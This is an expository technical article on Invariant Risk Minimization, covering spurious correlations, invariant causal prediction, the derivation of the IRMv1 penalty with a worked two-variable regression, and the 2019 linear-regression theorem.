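# Invariant Risk Minimization: its penalty, its guarantees for linear models, and its record against ordinary training in deep networks

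## Environments, risk and spurious correlations

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several known sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or countries. It aims to produce a model that also works on data from a new source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address a common failure of ordinary training, in which a model can score well on its training data by relying on a spurious correlation, one that holds in those data but breaks elsewhere. IRM has mathematical guarantees for linear models, but deep networks trained with it have usually done no better than those trained in the ordinary way.

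### Cows, camels and pooled data

The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. In the training pictures, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels on sand. A neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

Real systems have made this mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included water and seashore but no animal. They also trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Its error was 19% at the camera locations in the training data and 41% at new locations in the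 same region, although the mix of species was similar.

Newer models have the same problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, still relies on associations such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water. In one comparison in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), CLIP and the segmentation model SAM3, used without training on the task, did worse than an ordinary trained classifier. Several large pretrained models did well on a different set of tasks built from dog pictures, probably because their pretraining data contain so many dogs.

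A simple example shows why training on pooled data picks up the background. Suppose the photographs come from two countries. In the first, 80% of cows stand on grass, and in the second 90%; camels stand on sand in the same proportions. Bad light and odd angles make a rule based on body shape wrong on 30% of pictures in both countries. (The 80% and 90% are from the 2019 paper; the 30% is invented.) The background rule errs on 20% of pictures in one country and 10% in the other, so it errs on 15% of an evenly mixed pool, half the shape rule's error. Where the two rules disagree, the background rule is right more often, so a method that minimizes average error will follow it. In a third country, where the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass, the background rule is wrong every time, while the shape rule still errs on 30% of pictures.

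The training data contained evidence that the background was a less stable cue than shape. The reliability of the background changed from 80% to 90% between countries, while the reliability of shape stayed the same. Pooling the data discards this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers. The shuffling also erased the evidence about which patterns are stable from one writer to the next.

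Classifiers use the background even when shape alone would give a perfect answer, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) points out. This is harder to explain than the failure described so far, in which the shape rule was the less accurate one. It happens partly because some features are easier to learn than others. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) gives a numerical version of cows and camels in which the background signal is 100 times larger than the animal signal. A model can therefore use the background with small weights, which both gradient descent and most forms of regularization favor. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two inputs agree, and the network can learn this pattern from a certain number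 of examples. When the data also contain a simpler feature that merely correlates with the label, the same number of examples is no longer enough.

### Definitions

An environment $e$ (many papers write "domain") is one of the conditions under which someone collected data, with its own probability distribution over inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. A predictor $f$ turns an input into a guess at the label, and a loss function $\ell$ scores the guess. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

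$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. The background rule then has a risk of 0.2 in the first country and 0.1 in the second.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the examples from all training environments, ignores which environment each came from, and minimizes the average loss. This works well if future data follow the same distribution as the pool. IRM has a different target, the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk, which is the worst risk over the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of all environments that could occur:

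$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

If the third country belongs to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, the background rule has an OOD risk of 1 and the shape rule an OOD risk of 0.3. Training data alone is not enough to compute the OOD risk, because $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes unseen environments. Any guarantee about OOD risk therefore needs an assumption about how environments may differ.

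The maximum is also a severe standard. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) discusses cows and camels that appear on their usual background in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. A model that ignores the background is safest if the association may vanish or reverse. If the usual background still appears in more than 50% of pictures where the model is used, ignoring it can reduce accuracy. In the two-country example, the loss is 15 percentage points on the pooled data.

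A predictor $w \circ \Phi$ consists of a representation, or featurizer, $\Phi$ that turns an input into features and a classifier $w$ that maps those features to a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ is typically the last layer and $\Phi$ is everything before it. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in all environments, while an environmental, or spurious, feature has a relation to the label that changes between them. With equal numbers of cows and camels, an animal shaped like a cow is a cow 70% of the time in both countries, so shape is invariant. An animal on grass is a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, so background is environmental. An invariant predictor is a $w \circ \Phi$ whose classifier $w$ is optimal on the features $\Phi$ in every environment.

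### Why direct causes give stable predictions

Causal inference offers a reason to expect that invariant features exist. A structural equation model describes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus random noise. In a grain harvest, for example, rain and fertilizer determine the yield, and the yield helps determine the market price, so the model has one equation for yield and another for price. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the rest unchanged. If a government fixes the price of grain, the price equation becomes a constant, and price no longer helps predict yield. The yield equation stays the same, so a given amount of rain and fertilizer still produces the same distribution of yields. A drought reduces rainfall but also leaves the yield equation unchanged.

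Economists have discussed this property since the 1940s under the name autonomy. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) describe a causal mechanism as a property of the physical world that does not depend on its inputs. The invariance holds only if the intervention leaves the label's own equation unchanged, which a new seed variety would not do for crop yield. The list of direct causes must also be complete enough. Yield given rain alone can differ between regions if farmers in one of them use more fertilizer.

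Rojas-Carulla and colleagues connect this stability to worst-case risk. They assume that the label has the same distribution given some subset of the variables in every environment, including the test environment, and that the relation is linear. They prove that the regression on that subset then has the smallest possible worst-case squared error over all test distributions that respect the invariance. Roughly, this is because the remaining variables may carry no information in the test distribution, and relying on them can then only increase the error. The training data can show invariance only across the training environments, so invariance in the test environment has to be assumed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that any nontrivial guarantee for unseen environments is possible without such an assumption.

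### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used invariance to search for causes. If the direct causes of a label predict it in the same way in every environment, then variables that predict it in this way are candidate causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests every subset of the observed variables. In one version, it fits a single regression of the label on the subset, using all the data, and tests whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. It rejects the subsets that fail and returns the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

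One example comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of a target gene varied more in the knockout data than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed because the target's distribution was not stable without predictors. Once the activity of a particular second gene was taken into account, the difference between the two kinds of data was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene survives.

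If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, ICP's output contains only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the true set of direct causes is accepted with at least that probability, and whenever it is accepted, the intersection of the accepted subsets cannot contain anything outside it. The output may still be empty, as it is with a single environment, where the empty subset is accepted. ICP can recover all the direct causes only if the environments differ enough. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives conditions under which the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no descendant of the label, so the set of direct causes is the unique smallest invariant subset.

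For images, the first obstacle is the number of subsets. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, while a 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 variables and about $10^{236}$ subsets. Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such cases in polynomial time. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, avoid listing every subset by discarding whole groups at once, and they certify how close the answer is to the optimum.

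Pixels are also the wrong variables for ICP, a problem that faster search would not fix. The same pixel can show a cow's flank in one photograph and grass in the next. No fixed subset of pixels represents body shape, so none can be the set of causes that ICP searches for. Gu and colleagues can treat cows and camels as a subset-selection problem because they start with shape, background color and temperature as ready-made variables. With raw images, a person or an algorithm must first produce such variables. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same limit in existing invariance tests, which work on observed variables and do not learn a representation.

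### Two remedies that do not secure invariance

Robust optimization minimizes the worst training risk instead of the average, sometimes after subtracting a baseline for each environment so that noisy environments do not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this comes close to ERM with different weights. Minimizing the largest risk is the same as minimizing a number $M$, subject to every environment's risk, less its baseline, being at most $M$. Under standard regularity conditions, each constraint contributes a weight $\lambda_e \geq 0$, and the solution is a stationary point of the weighted sum $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$. In the two-country example, the background rule misclassifies between 10% and 20% of pictures under any weighting, against 30% for the shape rule, so no choice of weights favors shape. Robust optimization protects against new mixtures of the training environments,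 but the country with cows on sand is not such a mixture.

Distribution matching looks for features whose overall distribution is the same in every environment. Researchers developed it mainly for domain adaptation, where unlabeled data from the target environment are available. It runs into trouble when the causes themselves shift. If one region gets more rain than another, rain has a different distribution in each, and strict matching rules it out as a feature even though its effect on the harvest is the same. A shift in the labels does similar damage. Suppose half the animals are cows in the first environment and 90% in the second. Matched features force the classifier to say "cow" equally often in both. If it says so half the time, its accuracy in the second environment cannot exceed 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues give 20% for this case, which looks like a slip.)

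Matching can also align examples with different labels. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct two environments on the number line. Inputs in the first lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half; inputs in the second lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A simple rule that assigns label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right in both. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the distributions match perfectly, but every point then has opposite labels in the two environments. As a result, the two error rates of any classifier that uses the shifted inputs add up to 1.

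Arjovsky and colleagues proposed instead to learn a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

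## A two-variable regression: how the invariance penalty is built

Arjovsky and colleagues develop their method on a regression problem with two inputs, which they call Example 1. It is small enough to solve by hand. The input $X_1$ is a cause of the label $Y$, and the input $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0, 1)$$

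The second number in each bracket is a variance. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. $X_2$ behaves like a later measurement of $Y$ with an error variance of only 1, so in both environments it predicts $Y$ much better than $X_1$ does. Other environments may have a different $s$, up to some maximum, and may replace the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ with any others, such as one that always sets $X_2$ to a million.

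### Three regressions

A least-squares regression can use $X_1$, $X_2$ or both. These are the weights that each one gives in the two environments:

| Inputs | Formula for the weights | $s = 10$ | $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | $s/(s + \tfrac{1}{2})$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in both. When both inputs are available, least squares weights them by their precision. $X_1$ misses $Y$ with variance $s$ and $X_2$ misses it with variance 1, so the right balance depends on $s$. (A regression on no inputs, which always predicts zero, is also stable but useless.)

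To see what ERM does, write the predictor as $aX_1 + bX_2$. Its risk under squared loss is

$$R_s(a, b) = s(1 - a - b)^2 + s(1 - b)^2 + b^2$$

For fixed weights, the risk is linear in $s$, so pooling the two environments equally gives the same best weights as a single environment with $s = 15$, namely $a = 1/16$ and $b = 15/16$. The pooled predictor has a risk of about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, while the invariant predictor, $(1, 0)$, has risks of 10 and 20.

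That is a large sacrifice, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the environments to come. If only $s$ changes, the pooled predictor has lower risk than the invariant predictor until $s$ drops below about 0.88. At $s = 0.1$, the pooled predictor's risk is 0.88, against 0.1 for the invariant predictor. If the equation for $X_2$ changes, the pooled predictor's error can grow without limit. In an environment where $X_2$ is always a million, for example, its predictions are off by more than 900,000. Because $X_2$ can take arbitrarily large values across environments, $(1, 0)$ is the only one of these predictors with a finite OOD risk.

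Invariant causal prediction does badly here because the noise in $Y$ differs between environments. The version that compares the errors of a single pooled regression across environments would reject the correct subset, $X_1$ alone, because its error variances are 10 and 20. The variances are 0.957 and 0.978 for $X_2$ alone, and 0.918 and 0.957 for both inputs. With a thousand examples per environment, the test would usually miss differences that small, so it would accept both subsets and return the variable they share, $X_2$, as a cause of $Y$. The method's 95% guarantee does not apply, since it assumes that the noise in $Y$ stays the same.

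### The IRM problem

Arjovsky and colleagues ask for less than equal errors. By definition, the classifier $w$ of an invariant predictor only has to be optimal on its features $\Phi$ in every environment of a set $\mathcal{E}$, so that no other classifier $u$ has a lower risk:

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{u} R^e(u \circ \Phi) \quad \text{in every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best possible classifier predicts the conditional expectation of the label given the features. The definition is then equivalent to a statement about the data. For every feature value $h$ that occurs in two environments $e$ and $e'$,

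$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

In Example 1, the expected label given $X_1 = h$ is $h$ in both environments, but given $X_2 = h$ it is $0.952h$ in one and $0.976h$ in the other. The equation concerns only averages, so the spread of $Y$ around its average may differ between environments, as it does here. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, gives a version for cross-entropy with unrestricted classifiers in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which requires the label to be independent of the environment once the features are known.

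Stability is not enough, since the constant prediction of zero has it too. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{u} R^e(u \circ \Phi) \ \text{ in every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The problem has two levels. The outer level chooses $\Phi$ and $w$. The inner level finds the best classifier for $\Phi$ in each environment, to check the constraint that $w$ is optimal there. In neural network training, $\Phi$ changes at every step, so an exact method would have to solve all the inner problems again each time.

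### Measuring how far a classifier is from optimal

Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the hard constraints with a penalty, adding a term $\lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ to each environment's risk. Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Gradient descent requires $\mathbb{D}$ to vary smoothly with $\Phi$.

The obvious candidate is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier. For linear regression on features $\Phi$, that classifier has a formula:

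$$w_\Phi^e = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right]$$

This distance fails in Example 1. Take a representation that keeps $X_1$ and multiplies $X_2$ by a number $c$, together with the classifier $(1, 0)$, which uses only the first feature. At $c = 0$ the second feature is gone and $(1, 0)$ is optimal in both environments, so a good penalty should lead training toward $c = 0$. For any other $c$, the best classifier puts weight $1/(s+1)$ on the first feature and $s/((s+1)c)$ on the second. The smaller $c$ is, the larger the second weight has to be to undo the shrinking. The squared distance from $(1, 0)$ is

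$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

With $s = 10$, this penalty is about 83 at $c = 0.1$ and about 8,265 at $c = 0.01$, but zero at $c = 0$. Gradient descent would move away from the right answer, toward large $c$, where the penalty falls to 0.83. (The paper gives the limit as zero, which does not match the formula for this example.) Heavily regularizing the regression did not fix the problem.

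The matrix inverse causes the jump, and it is avoidable. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top] w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and the gap between their two sides shows how badly a given $w$ violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2$$

For the representation with the factor $c$, the left side is $(s, cs)$ and the right side is $(s, 2cs)$, so the penalty is $c^2s^2$. With $s = 10$, it is 1 at $c = 0.1$, 0.01 at $c = 0.01$ and 0 at $c = 0$. The penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and it has no jumps because it is a polynomial in $\Phi$ and $w$.

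### Reducing the classifier to the number 1

If $\Phi$ and $w$ are trained together, this penalty can shrink with no gain in invariance. Multiplying all features by 0.1 and the classifier by 10 leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged but reduces $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ by a factor of 100. Training could repeat this rescaling until the penalty had almost vanished.

The classifier can undo any invertible change to the features, so the split between $\Phi$ and $w$ is arbitrary. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix $w$ at some non-zero value and train only $\Phi$, looking for features that make this $w$ optimal in every environment.

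They could even fix $w$ at $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$, so that every feature but the first has no effect. That looks like too drastic a cut, and their Theorem 4 explains why it is harmless for linear predictors. Suppose each risk $R^e$ is a convex, differentiable function of a weight vector $v$. Then $v$ is the product $\Phi^\top w$ of some matrix $\Phi$ and some $w$ that is optimal in every environment if and only if

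$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

For the proof, suppose first that $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$. The derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is then zero, so $\Phi \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives the condition, since $w^\top \Phi = v^\top$. For the converse, suppose $v$ is orthogonal to all the gradients. Then some $\Phi$ maps every gradient to zero but discards no part of $v$, so some $w$ produces $v$ from $\Phi$. The derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero in every environment, and convexity makes $w$ optimal.

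The simplest such $\Phi$ has a single row, $v$ itself, and its classifier is the number 1, so the representation is already the whole predictor. In the theorem's condition, $v^\top \nabla R^e(v)$ is the derivative of the risk with respect to a number $w$ that multiplies all predictions, at $w = 1$. A linear predictor is therefore invariant if scaling its predictions slightly up or down would not lower the risk in any environment.

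At $(1, 0)$, the gradients of the two risks are $(0, -20)$ and $(0, -40)$. They are large because giving $X_2$ some weight would quickly reduce either risk. But both are orthogonal to $(1, 0)$, and rescaling a prediction based only on $X_1$ cannot give $X_2$ any weight.

The last step extends the penalty to other losses. For squared loss, the squared derivative with respect to $w$ is four times $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$, and $\lambda$ can absorb the factor. The derivative also exists for cross-entropy and other convex losses, and for a $\Phi$ that is a deep network. This gives IRMv1:

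$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

A network with several outputs multiplies them all by the same $w$. The two-level problem is now an ordinary loss with one extra term per environment. However, this term tests only rescaling, and some predictors that are not invariant also pass the test.

### Estimating the penalty from batches

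Training uses small random batches of examples, and squaring the derivative from one batch overestimates the penalty on average. If $\hat{g}$ is the derivative on one batch and $g$ is its true value, the average of $\hat{g}^2$ is $g^2$ plus the variance of $\hat{g}$. The variance term remains even when the true penalty is zero.

The error would be serious in Example 1. At the invariant predictor, $(1, 0)$, the true penalty is zero, but the derivative for a single example has a variance of $4s^2$. With 100 examples per batch, the squared estimate averages 4 in the first environment and 16 in the second, for a total of 20. For the pooled ERM predictor, the true total is about 0.69 and the squared estimate averages about 2.9. Training on the squared estimate would therefore penalize the invariant predictor about seven times as heavily as the pooled ERM predictor, which relies on $X_2$.

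Arjovsky and colleagues take two batches from the same environment and multiply their derivatives. The errors in independent batches are uncorrelated, so the product has the correct average, $g^2$, although it can be negative in a single step. Their sample code shuffles the examples, then puts those in even positions in one batch and those in odd positions in the other. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a study of concept directions in large language models, still uses this split for its IRM baseline.

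### Which predictors have zero penalty

For the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the derivative in an environment with variance $s$ is

$$g_s(a, b) = 2\left[ s\left((a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\right) + b^2 \right]$$

At the pooled weights, the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier is about $+0.59$ for $s = 10$ and $-0.59$ for $s = 20$, so the predictions are slightly too large for the first environment and slightly too small for the second. The best multipliers are 0.985 and 1.008, so the evidence that this predictor is not invariant is a correction of about 1% in each environment. Its two risks add up to about 1.9, compared with 30 for $(1, 0)$. IRMv1 ranks $(1, 0)$ above the pooled predictor only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

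With a single environment, many predictors have zero penalty. The equation $g_s(a, b) = 0$ describes an ellipse that passes through $(0, 0)$ and all three regressions for that environment. A second environment removes almost all of these solutions. If $g_{10}$ and $g_{20}$ are both zero, their difference is also zero, so the bracket that multiplies $s$ must be zero. That leaves $b^2 = 0$, so the bracket becomes $a(a - 1)$, and $a$ must be 0 or 1. Only $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ therefore have zero penalty in both environments. The risk term favors $(1, 0)$, the invariant predictor, because its total risk is 30, while always predicting zero has a total risk of 60.

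A barrier separates the two solutions. At their midpoint, $(0.5, 0)$, the penalties add up to 125 before multiplication by $\lambda$. With a large $\lambda$, gradient descent that starts near zero can get stuck near zero. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not convex and that the result depends on the starting point.

Each environment contributes one equation, whatever the number of inputs, so two environments are enough here because there are only two weights. In *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments* (Yin, Wang and Blei, 2021), the same calculation for three inputs and two environments gives two closed curves of predictors with zero penalty. The correct answer, $(3, 2, 0)$, is one point on these curves, so the penalty alone cannot identify it. Arjovsky and colleagues give a theorem on how many environments are needed for linear problems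 with many variables.

Yin and colleagues attribute the extra solutions to the condition $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$, which is a sum over the inputs, so positive and negative terms can cancel. They propose requiring each term to be zero, so for every input, either the weight or the derivative of the risk with respect to that weight must be zero. A single environment in Example 1 then has four solutions, the three regressions and $(0, 0)$, instead of an ellipse of them. In their three-input problem, two environments leave only the correct answer and zero. The stricter condition relies on the inputs being meaningful variables, some of which are causes and some not. The IRM condition does not refer to individual inputs, so it is better suited to pixels.

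### What remains at a finite penalty weight

IRMv1 reaches the invariant predictor only in the limit of infinite $\lambda$. The following weights are a fresh calculation from the equations of Example 1, not results from the 2019 paper. They minimize the IRMv1 objective exactly, with squared loss and unlimited data:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk at $s = 10$ | Risk at $s = 20$ |
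|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.28 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 3.55 | 6.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.235 | 6.14 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.115 | 7.93 | 15.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 8.95 | 17.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 9.49 | 19.0 |

The weight on $X_2$ shrinks slowly. A thousandfold increase in $\lambda$, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, reduces it only ninefold.

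The reason lies in the shape of the two ellipses, which touch at $(1, 0)$ without crossing. A predictor can therefore move away from $(1, 0)$ along both at once and stay close to zero penalty in each environment. Suppose it gives a small weight $b$ to $X_2$ and lowers the weight on $X_1$ by about $2.06b^2$, which is the best adjustment. The total penalty is then only about $0.8b^4$. The total risk, meanwhile, falls by about $60b$. For small $b$, a fourth power is tiny compared with $b$ itself, so some weight on $X_2$ always pays. The best amount is where the marginal gain equals the marginal cost:

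$$60 = 3.2 \, \lambda b^3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx 2.66 \, \lambda^{-1/3}$$

The formula gives 0.27 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 0.027 at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, close to the exact values.

The remaining weight of 0.026 on $X_2$ does little harm if $X_2$ keeps roughly its usual range in the new environment, but if $X_2$ is always a million there, the predictions are still off by about 26,000. By the worst-case standard that motivates IRM, the OOD risk in this example is infinite at every finite $\lambda$. The sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues uses a four-input version of Example 1 with smaller variances. It multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and the penalty by 1, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

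Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find a similar remainder in a different model, where the weight on a feature is the product of two trained parameters, as in a very small network. They sort training objectives by how the penalty behaves when the weight on a shortcut feature is close to zero. Some penalties remove the shortcut completely at a finite strength, but IRM's is among those that shrink it gradually and leave a remainder. For a single shortcut feature, the leading term of the IRM penalty is proportional to the square of the feature's weight, so the remainder falls roughly as $1/\lambda$, faster than in Example 1. Higher-order terms complicate this, and in their experiments the shortcut's weight under IRM did not always fall steadily as $\lambda$ rose.

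A ten-input version of Example 1 shows how IRMv1 does with real samples. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, five inputs are causes and five are effects, and there are three training environments with 10,000 examples each. The test data shuffle the effects across examples, so any weight on them adds error. The comparison includes an oracle, a model whose training data also have shuffled effects. These are the mean squared errors on the test data, averaged over 50 repetitions:

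| Environment | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Variance 1.5 | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| Variance 2 | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

IRMv1 removed most of the excess error in every environment, but its errors stayed slightly above the oracle's. A small remaining weight on the effects would produce this pattern, although sampling error and imperfect tuning could also contribute. When a fixed random rotation mixed the ten inputs, so that no single input was purely a cause or an effect, the IRMv1 errors barely changed.

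The result also depends on the size of the true weights. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, varied this size in a similar regression under four settings, with and without a hidden common cause and with two kinds of noise. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four settings when the true weights were typically around 1, but lost in all four when they were several times smaller. They link this to the classifier fixed at 1 and suggest that IRMv1 does well when the true weights are close to that value.

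The fixed classifier alone should not have this effect, because $\Phi$ can take any scale. A likelier cause, which they did not test, is that the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the data. If every variable in Example 1 is divided by 10, the risk falls by a factor of 100 and the penalty by a factor of 10,000. Setting $\lambda$ to 1,000 then has the effect that 10 had before, and the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.235 to 0.77, although only the units have changed. A value of $\lambda$ that works on one dataset may therefore be far too small on another.

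## The 2019 theorem for linear regression

Example 1 has two inputs, and two environments are enough to find its invariant predictor. For linear problems of any size, Arjovsky and colleagues proved in Theorem 9 that a predictor invariant across more than a certain number of training environments is invariant across all environments. That number grows with the number of inputs and reaches the hundreds even for small images. In experiments, IRMv1 has succeeded with far fewer environments on one kind of regression, but it has failed on other simple linear problems.

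### The assumptions

The theorem starts from variables that the model may not observe directly. Some of them, $Z_1$, cause the label. The others, $Z_2$, may be effects of the label or merely correlated with it. In environment $e$,

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S\,(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The label is a linear function of the causal variables plus noise, with the same weights $\gamma$ in every environment.
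- The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of the causal variables. It may correlate with $Z_2$, and its variance may change between environments.
- The input $X$ consists of $d$ numbers, which are a linear mixture of all the variables. The mixture is the same everywhere, and some matrix recovers $Z_1$ from $X$ exactly.
- The representation $\Phi$ is linear and has rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ independent features.
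- The training environments are in linear general position of degree $r$, a diversity condition.

The third assumption implies that some weight vector $v^*$ on the input reproduces the causal prediction $\gamma^\top Z_1$. To define general position, take any other predictor $v$, and let $x = v - v^*$ be the error in its weights. For each environment, compute

$$q_e(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right]x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e \varepsilon^e\right]$$

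which is half the gradient of the squared-error risk at $v$. Linear general position of degree $r$ requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments. It also requires that, for every non-zero $x$, the vectors $q_e(x)$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions. In other words, at every wrong predictor, the gradients from different environments must point in many different directions.

Under these assumptions, if one classifier $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every training environment, the predictor $\Phi^\top w$ is invariant in all environments. Peters and colleagues had earlier proved that invariant causal prediction recovers the direct causes when the data are Gaussian and the interventions are of certain types. Theorem 9 does not require Gaussian data, those types of intervention, or a causal graph.

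### Counting degrees of freedom

Suppose $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every training environment, and let $v = \Phi^\top w$. No change in $w$ can then lower the risk in any of these environments, so $\Phi q_e = 0$ for each one. Every $q_e$ therefore lies in the null space of $\Phi$, which has dimension $d - r$ because $\Phi$ has rank $r$. If $v$ differed from $v^*$, the vectors $q_e$ would span more than $d - r$ dimensions and could not all lie in that null space. So $v = v^*$. The proof does not use the risk term, because only one predictor satisfies the constraint.

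The bound on the number of environments comes from comparing equations with unknowns. A wrong predictor has $d$ unknown errors in its weights, and it takes another $r(d - r)$ numbers to specify which dimensions $\Phi$ discards. Each environment contributes $r$ equations, one for each feature that $\Phi$ keeps. With $m$ environments, the equations outnumber the unknowns when

$$rm > d + r(d - r), \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

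A system with more equations than unknowns usually has no solution. Arjovsky and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 10, which shows that, given enough environments, the sets of input covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero. Matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore satisfy general position with probability 1.

The count is somewhat loose because it treats all $d$ weights of the wrong predictor as free, although a predictor built from $r$ features has only $r$ free weights. Correcting this lowers the threshold to $d - r + 1$, a refinement that is not in the 2019 paper.

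The original bound gives these numbers:

| Inputs $d$ | Rank $r$ | $d - r + d/r$ | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 784 (a 28 by 28 image) | 10 | 852.4 | 853 |

A representation of higher rank discards fewer dimensions, so it needs fewer environments. But the rank is limited, because $\Phi$ must discard whatever correlates with the noise. If five of ten inputs are effects of the label, the rank is typically at most 5.

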